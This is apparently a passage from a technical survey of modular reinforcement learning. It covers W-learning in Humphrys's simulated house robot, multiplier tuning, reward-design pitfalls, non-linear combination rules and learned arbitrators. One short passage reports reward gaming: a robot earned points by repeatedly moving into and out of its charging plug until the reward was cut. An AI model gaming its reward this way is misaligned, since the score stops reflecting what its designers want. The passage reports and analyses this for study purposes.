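The predator module's reward was about seven times larger in the avoider, and its share of the states was about three times larger. The other two rewards hardly differed.

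In the forager, the predator module won mostly when the ant was carrying food and the nest did not lie along a diagonal. This happened because the ant perceived a diagonal direction only when the nest lay exactly on the diagonal, and rounded all other angles to north, south, east or west. The route to the nest was therefore more certain along a diagonal, and the nest module had higher W-values there. In the avoider, the predator module won most states with a predator in view, including those where the ant was still looking for food.

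Humphrys warns that the share of states a module wins is only a rough measure of its influence. A few important states can matter more than many that the ant rarely visits, and a weak module may win a state only because its action suits a stronger module.

### The house robot

The main test of the procedure was the house robot, which operated in a simulated house on a 15 × 15 grid. The house had three entrances and two inner walls that moved every 700 steps. People crossed the house and dropped dirt. A fire started with a probability of 1/70 at each step and then spread. The robot could move in eight directions or stay still. It sensed the direction of nearby things but not their distance, and it could detect only smoke through walls.

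The robot had to clean, put out fires, watch strangers, keep out of the family's way and return to its plug to recharge and empty its bag. Humphrys judged it by an overall score, which added or subtracted these points at each step:

| Event or situation | Points |
|---|---|
| Robot puts out a fire | +5 |
| Robot picks up dirt | +1 |
| Robot arrives at the plug | +0.1 |
| Robot gets in the way of family | −1 |
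| A stranger is in the house, unseen | −0.1 |
| A fire is burning | −0.1 |
| A fire is large | −0.5 |

In *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot*, Humphrys describes an earlier version of the score that gave 1 point for arriving at the plug. The best robot found in the search for good multipliers exploited this by continually moving into and out of the plug, and earned 29.590 points per 100 steps. Its plug module had a multiplier of only 0.34, compared with 0.93 for dirt and 1 for fire, so the multipliers were a poor guide to which goal controlled the robot. Humphrys then cut the points for the plug to 0.1.

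The search used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and recombines the best candidates. Each candidate was a set of eight multipliers. The search ran for 30 generations of 60 candidates, testing each candidate for 20,000 steps and using the overall score to decide which to keep. Humphrys ran a separate search for each of four ways of combining the modules and compared the results with three other controllers.

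| Controller | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Single Q-learner trained on the overall score | 6.285 |
| Best hand-written program | 8.612 |
| Hierarchical Q-learning | 13.641 |
| W-learning, each module seeing part of the state | 13.446 |
| W-learning, W-values based on the full state | 14.871 |
| W=Q | 15.313 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.212 |

The hand-written program followed a strict order of priority: fire, people, emptying the bag, then dirt. Long-Ji Lin's hierarchical Q-learning used five modules and an arbitrator that learned from the overall score which module to follow.

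In *The House Robot problem*, Humphrys explains why the single Q-learner did so badly. The robot had 1.2 million possible states and 9 actions, too many for a practical table, so the Q-learner used neural networks and never got close to the best policy. No other method could have beaten it if it had had a full table and unlimited experience in a world that met Q-learning's assumptions. Each module needed only a small table. W-learning on partial states scored almost as much as hierarchical Q-learning while storing about 1,600 values instead of 9.6 million.

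The three W-learning results improve with the accuracy of the W-values. With partial states, one W-value has to cover many different conflicts. The full-state version used neural networks and learned from 30,000 steps with random winners, so each W-value approached the module's average loss over all possible winners rather than its loss under the actual winner. Humphrys thought gradually reducing the randomness would have worked better. Negotiated W-learning avoids both problems.

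### What the scores leave open

The search used the overall score to choose the modules' multipliers, although the modules never learned from that score. For negotiated W-learning, testing could take up to 36 million steps (1,800 candidates for 20,000 steps each). W-learning on partial states also relearned its W-values for 50,000 steps per candidate, for a total of up to 126 million steps. The single Q-learner had only 140,000 steps of experience, although it replayed each one 30 times. Humphrys also adjusted the Q-learner's network by hand.

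The highest of 1,800 noisy test scores is also likely to be partly luck, and Humphrys does not report retesting the winning multipliers. Luck could contribute to the gap between 14.871 and 15.313, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between 6.285 and 18.212.

Humphrys notes that the four rules don't need an overall score in practice, because a designer can adjust the multipliers by watching the robot. Humphrys used the search to give each rule the same amount of effort, so the comparison among the four rules is fairer than the comparison with the single Q-learner. But each rule still had only one search in one simulated world. Humphrys writes that the experiments are not "completely definitive" and that a more complex world would be needed to separate the methods properly.

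### Comparing the multipliers

The searches found very different multipliers for the four rules.

| Module receives its reward when | W-learning, partial state | W-learning, full state | W=Q | Negotiated W-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot picks up dirt | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Robot arrives at the plug | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Robot loses sight of a wall | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
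| Wall stays in the same direction | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Robot identifies a person | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| A known stranger is in sight | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Robot is not in the family's way | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| Robot puts out a fire | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 |

Only the ratios between multipliers within a column matter, and they don't match the ratios in the overall score. A fire is worth five pickups in the score, but the fire module's multiplier is only 0.39 times the dirt module's under negotiated W-learning and 1.49 times under full-state W-learning. The score measures an event's value to the house, while a multiplier only has to be large enough for its module to win the right states. A module with large action gaps can win them with a small multiplier.

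The family module shows the effect of the combination rule most clearly. It receives its reward at every step unless the robot is on the same square as a family member. With Humphrys's discount factor of 0.6, its Q-values are therefore close to 2.5 times its multiplier in most states, whatever the robot does. Under W=Q, the multiplier of 0.74 from negotiated W-learning would give it Q-values of about 1.85, enough to beat most other modules even with no family nearby. The search under W=Q produced a multiplier of 0.08 instead, which lowers the Q-values to about 0.2. Negotiated W-learning can use the larger multiplier because it uses only the differences between Q-values, so the constant part cancels out.

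Some of the other differences may be accidents of the search. The values in the table all fit a scale of 16 settings between 0.01 and 1, which would give about 4.3 billion combinations of the eight multipliers. Each search could test at most 1,800 of them. When Humphrys plotted the results of the earlier search, the one that exploited the plug, some combinations far from the best one scored nearly as high. A designer should therefore not copy multipliers from one rule to another, or treat a single set as the correct one.

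### Too much exaggeration

A module whose multiplier is far too large can keep almost all the others from ever taking control. If the wall module, which could freeze the robot, had a multiplier of 1 and the others had 0.001, standing still beside a wall would have a Q-value of 2.5 for the wall module, while no other module could lose more than 0.0025 in any state. All four searches gave the wall module a multiplier of 0.08 or less.

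Excessive safety penalties can also stop an agent from moving. Suppose a car gets 1 for crossing a junction, 0 for waiting and a penalty of P for a collision, and each crossing has a 1% risk of a collision. The expected reward for crossing is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × P

This is positive if P is below 99. Above 99, the best policy is never to cross. The limit rises to 999 if the car drives well enough to reduce the risk to 0.1%, and falls to 9 if it drives badly enough to raise the risk to 10%. A penalty that is reasonable for a good driver can therefore stop a beginner from ever crossing.

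A designer can use the same calculation to check whether a penalty is too small. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) uses it to find how many kilometres per collision would give driving the same value as staying parked under a given reward function. If a successful trip is worth 1 and the penalty for a collision is 99, the rewards and penalties cancel out at one collision for every 99 successful trips. If the trips are 10 km long and the crash happens halfway through one, that is a collision every 995 km.

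Nine of the reward functions examined from published research on self-driving cars contained enough detail for the calculation. Seven gave a higher total reward to a trip that ended in a crash halfway than to staying parked. The other two gave parking a higher total than a trip that was certain to end in a crash, but still rewarded driving at far too high a crash rate. Even under the strictest function, driving earned more than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 is estimated to.

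Designers have a reason to keep these penalties low. With realistic penalties, a car that still drives badly can earn more reward by staying parked, and then it never learns to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. With the second method, the final reward function still reflects the designer's real tolerance for risk.

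Recent driving studies report the same kind of excessive caution. *DriveMind* (2025) compares several reward functions and notes that if the only reward is a penalty for collisions, the best policy is often to stay still. Another of the reward functions, which had large safety penalties, produced comfortable but overly cautious driving. In *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025), the car had to recover from a skid without hitting anything. Raising the safety weight from 0.8 to 1.2, with the other weights fixed, lowered the car's success rate.

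A designer can counter this by penalising inaction. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists base penalties of 5 for collisions and 3.5 for unnecessary idling. In the junction example, a penalty of 1 for waiting would raise the limit on P from 99 to 199. But with P still at 99, the car would cross at any risk below 2%, instead of below 1%.

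An excessive multiplier is easier to correct with separate Q-functions. The designer can lower it and the car will start crossing again, because its driving module learned its Q-values independently of the penalty. A car trained on the summed reward may never have learned how to cross.

### The risks of tuning by trial and error

Adjusting multipliers and watching the result is trial and error, which is also how most researchers design reward functions. All eight research groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92% of whom had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. Humphrys had already called reward functions the "black art" of reinforcement learning, and suspected that the odd-looking numbers in many papers came from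 long tuning.

Booth and colleagues tested the results of such tuning in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its task is to be not hungry for as many steps as possible. A reward function for this task is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

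They trained Q-learners with 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did the task, then changed the discount factor and ranked them again. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning rate instead gave a correlation of 0.11. With one of the reward functions, the agent avoided hunger on about 94,000 of its 400,000 training steps when the discount factor was 0.8, but on only about 13,000 when it was 0.99.

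Multiplying the Q-values after learning avoids part of this problem, because the multiplier has no effect on what a module learns or how fast. But the discount factor affects the action gaps, so the designer has to retune the multipliers after changing it.

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 experts to design a reward function for the task and to choose a learning algorithm and its settings. Of these, 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy failed in at least some layouts. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted functions were correct, compared with 47% when food and water were in opposite corners. One expert gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. This ranks the situations sensibly, but the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3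 at most steps. Most experts judged how good each situation was and gave little thought to how the rewards would add up.

Many experts also tuned their rewards too closely to one algorithm. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 experts who had tried several reward functions and whose final choice was correct in the easiest layouts. Fifteen had rejected a function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms.

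A designer can reduce these risks by testing multipliers in several environments, as Humphrys did with about 30 random house layouts per test. Keeping the overall score fixed while adjusting the multipliers also helps. Knox and colleagues object to changing the definition of a task to suit a learner, but accept changes when the agent's behaviour shows that the designer misunderstood the goal. Humphrys made that kind of change when correcting the points for the plug.

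### Suppliers who inflate their own rewards

So far, one designer has chosen all the multipliers. If different people or companies supply the modules, each supplier has a reason to exaggerate. Under the sum, multiplying a module's rewards by 10 gives its supplier's goal more control, so every supplier may do it.

Dividing each module's values by their range cancels the multiplier, but suppliers can still change the relative sizes of the values. Suppose a food module and a safety module evaluate four actions, and both already have a range of 1.

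| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, true values | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Safety, true values | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of true values | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Food, reported values | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum with reported food values | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

With true values, the agent takes action 2, a good compromise. If the food supplier reports a value of 0 for every action except its favourite, the agent takes action 1. The true value for food rises from 0.8 to 1, while the true value for safety falls from 0.9 to 0.3. Range normalisation can't detect the false report because the reported values still run from 0 to 1. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help either, because the false report's standard deviation is 0.43, close to the true report's 0.41.

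If the safety supplier responds by reporting (0, 0, 1, 0), actions 1 and 3 tie with a sum of 1 and the compromise gets 0. The agent then takes an action with a true total of 1.3 or 1, although one worth 1.7 was available.

A supplier can produce a similar distortion by changing the reward function. Suppose a food module receives 1 for a meal, 0.8 for a snack and 0 otherwise. If the supplier raises the reward for a meal to 100, normalising by the range reduces the reward for a snack to 0.008. Raising the higher reward has no effect in a module with only two reward values, because normalising always turns them into 1 and 0. Its supplier would have to change which events earn the reward, or how often they occur.

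*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies the same problem in language models. Several groups, such as departments of one company, each submit a reward model that scores possible answers. A provider trains one language model to maximise the sum of the scores, weighted by the size of each group, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The scores can't be negative, and the provider normalises them so that each group's scores either have a maximum of 1 or add up to 1.

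Sun and colleagues proved that normalisation does not make honesty the best strategy. Suppose a group gives different scores to at least two answers, and its lowest score is above 0. If the trained model still gives every answer some probability, the group can always gain by lowering the score of its least favourite answer, whatever the other groups report. When the scores must add up to 1, it also raises the score of its favourite. If the lowest score is already 0, the group can't lower it further, but they also show that some other false report will usually benefit the group.

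To prevent misreporting, Sun and colleagues charge each group for the loss its report causes the others. They proved that with such payments no group can gain by misreporting its scores or its size. The same charge works in the food example. Without the food module, the agent would take action 3, which is worth 1 to safety. An honest food report changes the choice to action 2, worth 0.9 to safety, so the food supplier pays 0.1 and is left with 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The false report changes the choice to action 1, worth 0.3 to safety, so the supplier pays 0.7 and is left with 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The supplier therefore does better by reporting honestly.

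Experiments tested this with Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. In one task, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. In another, one group wanted faithful summaries and the other wanted good ones. A group could exaggerate its size or subtract part of the other group's scores from its own. Without payments, both strategies gave the group a model it liked better. With payments, honesty was the best of the strategies tested. To save computing time, the experiments selected each final model from a limited set of blends of models trained on one reward each, so they illustrate the theory without testing a full training run for every report.

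Payments work only if suppliers care about the charge and measure it in the same unit as the value of their goal. Calculating the payments exactly for a language model also takes an extra training run for each group, to see what the model would be like without that group. A modular agent can do the equivalent calculation for a single decision by leaving one module out of the sum. But if the Q-values are too high because each module learns them as if it will be in control later, the charges will also be wrong.

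## What to do when no fixed multiplier gives the wanted behaviour

A fixed multiplier can fail because a goal needs extra weight only in certain states, because the best outcome is a compromise that no weighted sum selects, or because one goal must come before another however much reward the other would bring. Each problem needs a different change to the combination rule. The agent can also learn when to favour each module, but then someone has to write an overall reward for it to learn from.

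### A goal that needs more weight in some states only

A multiplier can be too blunt for Humphrys's example with seven modules, where the sum overrules the module with the most to lose.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Modules 2 to 7, each | 3 | 5 |
| Sum | 28 | 30 |

If the designer multiplies module 1's Q-values by m, the sum for action 1 becomes 10m + 18, which is above 30 when m is above 1.2. But the multiplier also strengthens module 1 in every other state. Suppose that in another state module 1 has an action gap of 5 and the other six modules have a combined gap of 5.4 in the opposite direction. If the designer wants the agent to take the action favoured by the six there, m has to be below 1.08, so no value of m works in both states.

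The conflict is worse if every module has a crucial state of its own. Suppose there are seven such states, each with the numbers in the table but with a different module in the place of module 1. If M is the sum of all seven multipliers, module i wins its crucial state when

10mᵢ > 2(M − mᵢ)

This means mᵢ has to be more than a sixth of M. Seven modules can't each have more than a sixth of the total, so no set of multipliers lets them all win. Humphrys argues informally that a module can outweigh the others combined if its Q-values are on a larger scale, but the modules can't all be on a larger scale than each other.

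Before changing the rule, the designer should check whether action 2 is a mistake. If the Q-values are accurate and the designer cares only about the total reward, action 2 is better, because 30 is more than 28. Humphrys argues that the agent may lose module 1 for good, so that it can't contribute to the total later, but module 1's value of 0 for action 2 already includes that loss. The argument is stronger when the Q-values are inaccurate. The other six modules may each have a value of 5 only because their Q-values were calculated as if each module would control the agent afterwards, which can't be true of all six. Relearning the values with Sarsa would show whether their advantage is real.

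If the designer doesn't want the agent to sacrifice one goal for many small gains, a different rule for selecting actions may be enough. W-learning and the rule that minimises the largest loss both select the crucial module's action in all seven states without multipliers.

Another remedy is a multiplier that depends on the state. For example, a cleaning robot could double its charging module's Q-values whenever its battery is below 20%. The designer should apply this multiplier to the finished Q-values, not to the rewards. If charging brought a reward of 2 with a low battery and 1 otherwise, the module could gain by letting the battery run down first. With γ = 0.9, waiting six steps for the larger reward would be worth 2 × 0.9⁶, or about 1.06, compared with 1 for charging now.

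Different discount factors can also make a fixed multiplier fail. Suppose two rewards are equally far away in different directions. One is worth 10 to a module with γ = 0.5, and the other 6 to a module with γ = 0.9. The agent prefers the first reward when both are immediately available, but the second when both are one step away, because 10 × 0.5 is less than 6 × 0.9. At a distance of n steps, the agent prefers the first reward only if the first module's multiplier is above 0.6 × 1.8ⁿ, which is about 11 at five steps and 214 at ten. The designer can avoid the reversal by giving both modules the same discount factor.

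Gupta and colleagues also attribute the failure of summed Q-values in Qbert to state-dependent importance, but they did not test this explanation separately. Their modules used ordinary Q-learning, so overestimated Q-values may also have contributed. An agent with the same kind of modules and state-dependent weights learned to play well, but those weights could have compensated for either problem.

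### Compromises that no weighted sum selects

Suppose a cleaning robot can follow one of three plans, with the following total rewards.

| Plan | Dirt | Charging | Sum | Largest shortfall from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only clean | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Only charge | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Do some of each | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

The mixed plan has a higher weighted sum than the cleaning plan only if the charging multiplier is more than 1.5 times the dirt multiplier, and a higher sum than the charging plan only if the dirt multiplier is more than 1.5 times the charging multiplier. Both conditions can't hold at once, so no weighted sum selects the mixed plan. If the mixed plan gave 6 for each goal instead of 4, equal multipliers would select it. On a graph with one goal on each axis, a weighted sum can select the mixed plan only if it lies on or above the straight line between the other two plans.

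The mixed plan is still Pareto-optimal, which means that no other plan is better for one goal without being worse for the other. The set of all Pareto-optimal outcomes is called the Pareto front. If good days can make up for bad ones, alternating is better than the mixed plan, because a robot that cleans one day and charges the next averages 5 for each goal instead of 4. The mixed plan makes sense only if the robot has to do reasonably well at both goals every day.

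A non-linear rule can select such a compromise. The Chebyshev rule sets a reference value zᵢ for each goal, slightly above the best value found so far, and takes the action with the smallest value of

maxᵢ wᵢ |Qᵢ(x, a) − zᵢ|

With equal weights and a reference value of 10 for both goals, it selects the mixed plan, whose largest shortfall is 6.

Humphrys's rule of minimising the largest loss is similar, but it measures each loss from the module's best value in the current state instead of from one reference value for the whole task. For example, suppose the value for dirt is 1 for both of the robot's actions, and the value for charging is 9 for one action and 3 for the other. With reference values of 10, the largest shortfall is 9 for both actions, so the Chebyshev rule ranks them equally. Humphrys's rule gives largest losses of 0 and 6, so it selects the better action.

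With either rule, the designer still has to set the sizes of the rewards. If they multiplied the charging rewards by 10, the largest shortfalls in the table would be 100, 10 and 60, and the Chebyshev rule would select the plan that only charges.

Humphrys also considered choosing the action whose lowest Q-value across the modules is highest, following a principle associated with the philosopher John Rawls. But a module with low Q-values for every action then controls the agent. For example, if one module values two actions at 0.10 and 0.11 and another values them at 9 and 1, the agent takes the second action. Choosing the action with the most equal Q-values is no better, because those values may all be low.

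Another option is to multiply the Q-values together. The products for the three plans are 0, 0 and 16, so this rule selects the mixed plan. Rescaling one module doesn't change the choice because it multiplies every product by the same number, but adding a constant to its values can. Adding 10 to every charging value would change the products to 100, 0 and 56, and the robot would only clean. The rule also fails if some Q-values are negative.

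### How well the Chebyshev rule works in practice

In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) compared weighted sums with the Chebyshev rule in two small simulated worlds. Their agents learned a separate Q-value for each goal. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine looks for treasure and receives a penalty of 1 for each step. The more valuable treasures are farther away. Shah and Jeewa trained an agent with each of 11 pairs of weights and repeated the experiment ten times.

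The world has ten Pareto-optimal outcomes. The weighted sums found two of them and the Chebyshev rule found three. Pareto Q-learning, which learns many trade-offs at once instead of combining the goals with weights, found nine.

The weighted sums produced only the two extremes. With discounting, the nearest treasure was worth 1 with a time penalty of 1, and the farthest was worth 18.61 with a penalty of 8.64. One compromise that the Chebyshev rule found was worth 1.96 with a penalty of 4.095. No weighted sum would select this compromise, because with weights that add up to 1, the weight on treasure would have to be above about 0.76 for it to beat the nearest treasure and below about 0.21 for it to beat the farthest.

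The second world, Four-Room, gave the opposite result. There the agent collects three kinds of shapes, each a separate goal. With 64 sets of weights, the weighted sums found more non-dominated outcomes than the Chebyshev rule (12 versus 9 in Shah and Jeewa's table, 14 versus 11 in their text). Nobody knows the full Pareto front of this world, so we can't tell how many outcomes each method missed. Pareto Q-learning needed too much memory to run there.

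Both rules also lost good outcomes that they had found earlier in training, and many sets of weights led to the same outcome. The Chebyshev rule can reach some compromises that a weighted sum can't, but it doesn't find them reliably. It is worth trying when the designer can describe a compromise that the weighted sum never selects.

The search also took about 51 million training steps, 800,000 for each of the 64 sets of weights. A designer with separately trained modules could try all 64 sets without retraining any Q-function, though with the usual risk of overestimated Q-values.

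### Why non-linear rules need past rewards

An agent that maximises a weighted sum of its rewards can ignore the ones it has already received, because they add the same amount to the total for every action. Past rewards can change which action is best if the agent combines its rewards with a non-linear rule.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example with two goals. The agent's first step brings a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4), with equal probability, and leads to the same state either way. In that state, the agent chooses between an action that brings (4, 0) and one that brings (0, 4). The designer wants the lower of the two totals to be as high as possible in every run.

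An agent that remembers its first reward can choose the opposite one and always finish with (4, 4), for a score of 4. An agent that knows only its current state will choose wrongly half the time and finish with (8, 0) or (0, 8), for a score of 0, so its average score is 2.

The agent therefore needs to include its past rewards in the state. If R is the discounted sum of the rewards so far and u is the non-linear function, the agent at step t takes the action with the highest value of

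u(R + γᵗQ(x, a))

Here R and Q(x, a) each contain one number per goal. In general, the agent also has to learn separate Q-values for each combination of x and R, because its later choices depend on R. This can make the learning problem much larger.

Vamplew and Foale point out a practical consequence that earlier work had overlooked. This agent needs rewards for as long as it operates, even if its policy never changes, whereas an ordinary Q-learner no longer needs them once it has finished learning. Supplying rewards is easy in a video game but harder for a robot whose training rewards came from thermal cameras or motion-capture sensors in a laboratory. Some tasks are exceptions, such as those where the agent always has the same past rewards when it reaches a given state.

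If the rewards won't be available later, the designer can train a model to predict them from the recorded steps. But a model that predicts average rewards would give (2, 2) for the first step in the example, and the agent can't use that to choose its next action. Vamplew and Foale add an alternative first action that always gives a total of (3, 3). This is worse than the 4 an agent can get if it observes its rewards, but better than the 2 it gets if it can't. They therefore recommend using the reward model during training as well, so that the agent learns a policy suited to the information it will have.

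### Goals with strict priority

A designer may want safety to come before tidiness in every state. A large enough multiplier can achieve this in principle. Suppose the Q-values for tidiness have a range of 10, and the smallest safety gap that matters is 0.1. The safety multiplier m must then satisfy 0.1m > 10, so m must be above 100.

Such a large multiplier also magnifies errors. If the safety values also span a range of 10, an error of 1% of that range is 0.1. Multiplying by 100 increases the error to 10, which is as large as the whole range for tidiness. When two actions are equally safe, the agent should choose the tidier one, but the error may make it choose the other.

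More levels of priority make this worse. If a third goal's values also span 10, and the smallest important gap for the second goal is 0.1, the second goal needs a multiplier above 100. The first goal then needs one above 10,100.

Lexicographic Q-learning compares the goals in order instead of adding them. The name comes from the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. With two goals, the agent chooses an action as follows:

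1. Find the highest safety Q-value in the current state.
2. Keep every action whose safety Q-value is within a small tolerance of the highest.
3. Among those actions, take the one with the highest Q-value for tidiness.

The tolerance is necessary because learned Q-values are almost never exactly equal. If each safety value may be wrong by up to 0.1, the difference between two equally safe actions may be wrong by up to 0.2, so the tolerance should be at least 0.2. The agent will then ignore real safety gaps smaller than that. An agent using a large multiplier can't detect such gaps reliably either, but the tolerance keeps errors in the safety values from overriding tidiness.

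Thresholded Q-learning is useful when the first goal, here safety, only has to reach a certain level. The agent replaces each safety value Q₁ with min(Q₁, C), where C is that level. It then picks the action with the highest capped value and uses tidiness to break ties. Here is an example of one state with C = 8.

| | Safety | Safety, capped at 8 | Tidiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 9.5 | 8 | 2 |
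| Action 2 | 8.3 | 8 | 7 |
| Action 3 | 6 | 6 | 10 |

A lexicographic agent with a tolerance of 0.2 takes action 1. A thresholded agent treats actions 1 and 2 as equally safe and takes action 2. An agent that sums the original Q-values takes action 3, which has the highest sum but is below the safety threshold. If no action reached the threshold, the thresholded agent would take the safest one.

Neither method needs the two goals to have comparable units. If the designer multiplies all the safety rewards by 10, multiplying the tolerance or the threshold by 10 restores the original behaviour. The threshold also depends on the zero point of the safety rewards, so if the designer adds k to every safety reward in a task that never ends, they must add k/(1 − γ) to the threshold to keep the same behaviour.

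However, small concessions can add up. If the safety module learns its Q-values as if it will always be in control, a tolerance of 0.2 allows a loss of up to 0.2 at every step, or a discounted total of up to 2 when γ = 0.9. Sarsa modules reduce this problem, but they have to learn again whenever the tolerance changes.

When a threshold applies to the total reward for a whole run, the agent also has to count past rewards. A robot that needs 8 units of charge and already has 6 needs only 2 more, so it has to compare the threshold with the sum of its past and future rewards.

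Strict priority is a poor way to avoid a difficult judgement about relative importance, because a lexicographic agent gives up any amount of tidiness for a safety gain just above the tolerance. For the house robot, the hand-written program with a strict order of priority scored less than half as much as negotiated W-learning.

### Why no neutral rule always works

A designer who combines modules from different suppliers may not be able to find a rule that works whatever scales the suppliers used, because of the impossibility result mentioned earlier from *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming* (Bhat, Isbell and Mateas, 2006).

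With three or more actions, no rule for combining the modules' preferences can meet all five of these conditions: it accepts any set of modules, it follows any preference they all share, it compares two actions without considering the others, it ignores the scale of the Q-values, and it doesn't let one module always get its way. A majority vote meets all five when there are only two actions, apart from ties.

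The familiar rules fail in different ways.

| Rule | Condition it fails |
|---|---|
| Sum of Q-values, or highest single Q-value | The scale of the Q-values should not matter |
| Sum after dividing by the range in each state | Other available actions should not matter |
| Product of Q-values | The rule should accept any modules, including those with negative Q-values |
| Majority vote on each pair of actions | The rule should accept any modules, but some sets of modules make the votes go in a circle |
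| Lexicographic order with no tolerance | No module should always get its way |

Minimising the largest loss fails two of the conditions, because it depends on both scale and the other available actions. Suppose one module values actions A and B at 10 and 7, and another values them at 4 and 6. The largest loss is 2 under A and 3 under B, so the agent takes A. If we add an action C that the modules value at 0 and 10, the largest losses become 6 for A, 4 for B and 10 for C. The agent then takes B, although the values of A and B haven't changed.

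The impossibility result is a problem only when the scales are arbitrary, in which case information about the relative importance of the goals has to come from somewhere else. Simpkins and Isbell report that Bhat and colleagues proposed a "benevolent dictator", a special module that decides between the others, without specifying how it should decide.

### Arbi-Q: learning which module to obey

Simpkins and Isbell's Arbi-Q makes this special module a reinforcement learner. The arbitrator has its own Q-function, with one value for each module in each state, and learns from an overall reward. At every step:

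1. The arbitrator chooses a module, usually the one with the highest value in the current state and occasionally a random one.
2. The chosen module selects an action, and the agent takes it.
3. The arbitrator updates its value for the chosen module, using the overall reward.
4. Every module updates its own Q-value for the action, using its own reward.

The sizes of the modules' rewards don't affect which module the arbitrator chooses. Suppose a rabbit will meet a wolf in two steps if it follows its food module, but will stay safe if it follows its wolf module. The overall reward is 0.5 for a safe step without food and 0 for meeting the wolf. Over two steps with γ = 0.9, following the food module is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5, and following the wolf module is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. The arbitrator therefore chooses the wolf module, even if the food module's Q-values are ten times larger.

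Simpkins and Isbell report that Arbi-Q learned equally well with Q-learning and Sarsa modules. This makes sense because the arbitrator evaluates each module by the results of following its choices, not by the module's own predictions.

The arbitrator may need the full state of the world as input. In the rabbit's 5 × 5 grid, the positions of the rabbit, the food and the wolf give 25³ = 15,625 states. A single Q-learner with four actions needs 62,500 table entries. An arbitrator with two modules needs 31,250, and each module adds 2,500. The saving depends on having fewer modules than actions. Humphrys's house robot had eight modules and nine actions, so a similar arbitrator would need 9.6 million entries, compared with 10.8 million for a single Q-learner.

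Arbi-Q also can't choose a compromise that no module ranks first. Gupta and colleagues explain its poor results in their version of the rabbit's world by this limitation.

### GRACIAS: learning a multiplier for each state

Gupta and colleagues' GRACIAS keeps the modules' Q-values but learns how much weight to give them in each state. Its arbitrator is a neural network that produces a weight between 0 and 1 for each module. At every step:

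1. The arbitrator observes the state and produces the weights wᵢ(x).
2. Each module provides its Q-values for all the actions.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest value of Σᵢ wᵢ(x)Qᵢ(x, a).
4. The arbitrator learns from the overall reward, treating the set of weights as the action it took.
5. Each module learns from its own reward, as in ordinary Q-learning.

The arbitrator can't use ordinary Q-learning because there are infinitely many possible weights. Gupta and colleagues used DDPG, a method for continuous actions. One network estimates the long-term overall reward for a set of weights, and another adjusts the weights to raise this estimate. During training, the agent sometimes adds random noise to the weights to explore.

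GRACIAS can solve the seven-module problem by giving module 1 a weight of 1 in the crucial state and each of the others a weight below 10/12, or about 0.83. In other states, it can weight all the modules equally. The ordinary sum is the special case in which the weights are always equal, and Arbi-Q is the case in which one module has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0.

Learning can be unstable because the modules and the arbitrator change at the same time. Early in training, the same weights in the same state may lead to a different action than before, because the modules' Q-values have changed. Gupta and colleagues showed that learning converges under certain conditions if the modules learn much faster than the arbitrator. It converges only to a local optimum, so small changes to the arbitrator would not improve the result, but a very different policy might. Their proof assumes that the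 modules store their Q-values in tables, but their experiments used neural networks.

Normalising the modules first may still help. If one module's Q-values are 1,000 times too large, all its useful weights lie near 0.001, and the arbitrator has to learn to make very small adjustments. GRACIAS worked with the skewed scales that Gupta and colleagues tested, but it may not work with every scale.

State-dependent weights can't produce every compromise. In a state where three actions are worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), GRACIAS can't select the third action with any weights, because the agent still takes the action with the highest weighted sum. A designer who wants the third action needs a non-linear rule or a learner that chooses the action directly.

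### The cost of an overall reward

Both methods require someone to write an overall reward function, which Humphrys's combination rules were meant to avoid. Simpkins and Isbell suggest asking why the agent has each goal. The rabbit eats and avoids the wolf to live longer, so the overall reward should measure how long it lives. They also suggest imagining the overall reward as the score in a video game. Pac-Man eats pellets and runs from ghosts or chases them to raise the score.

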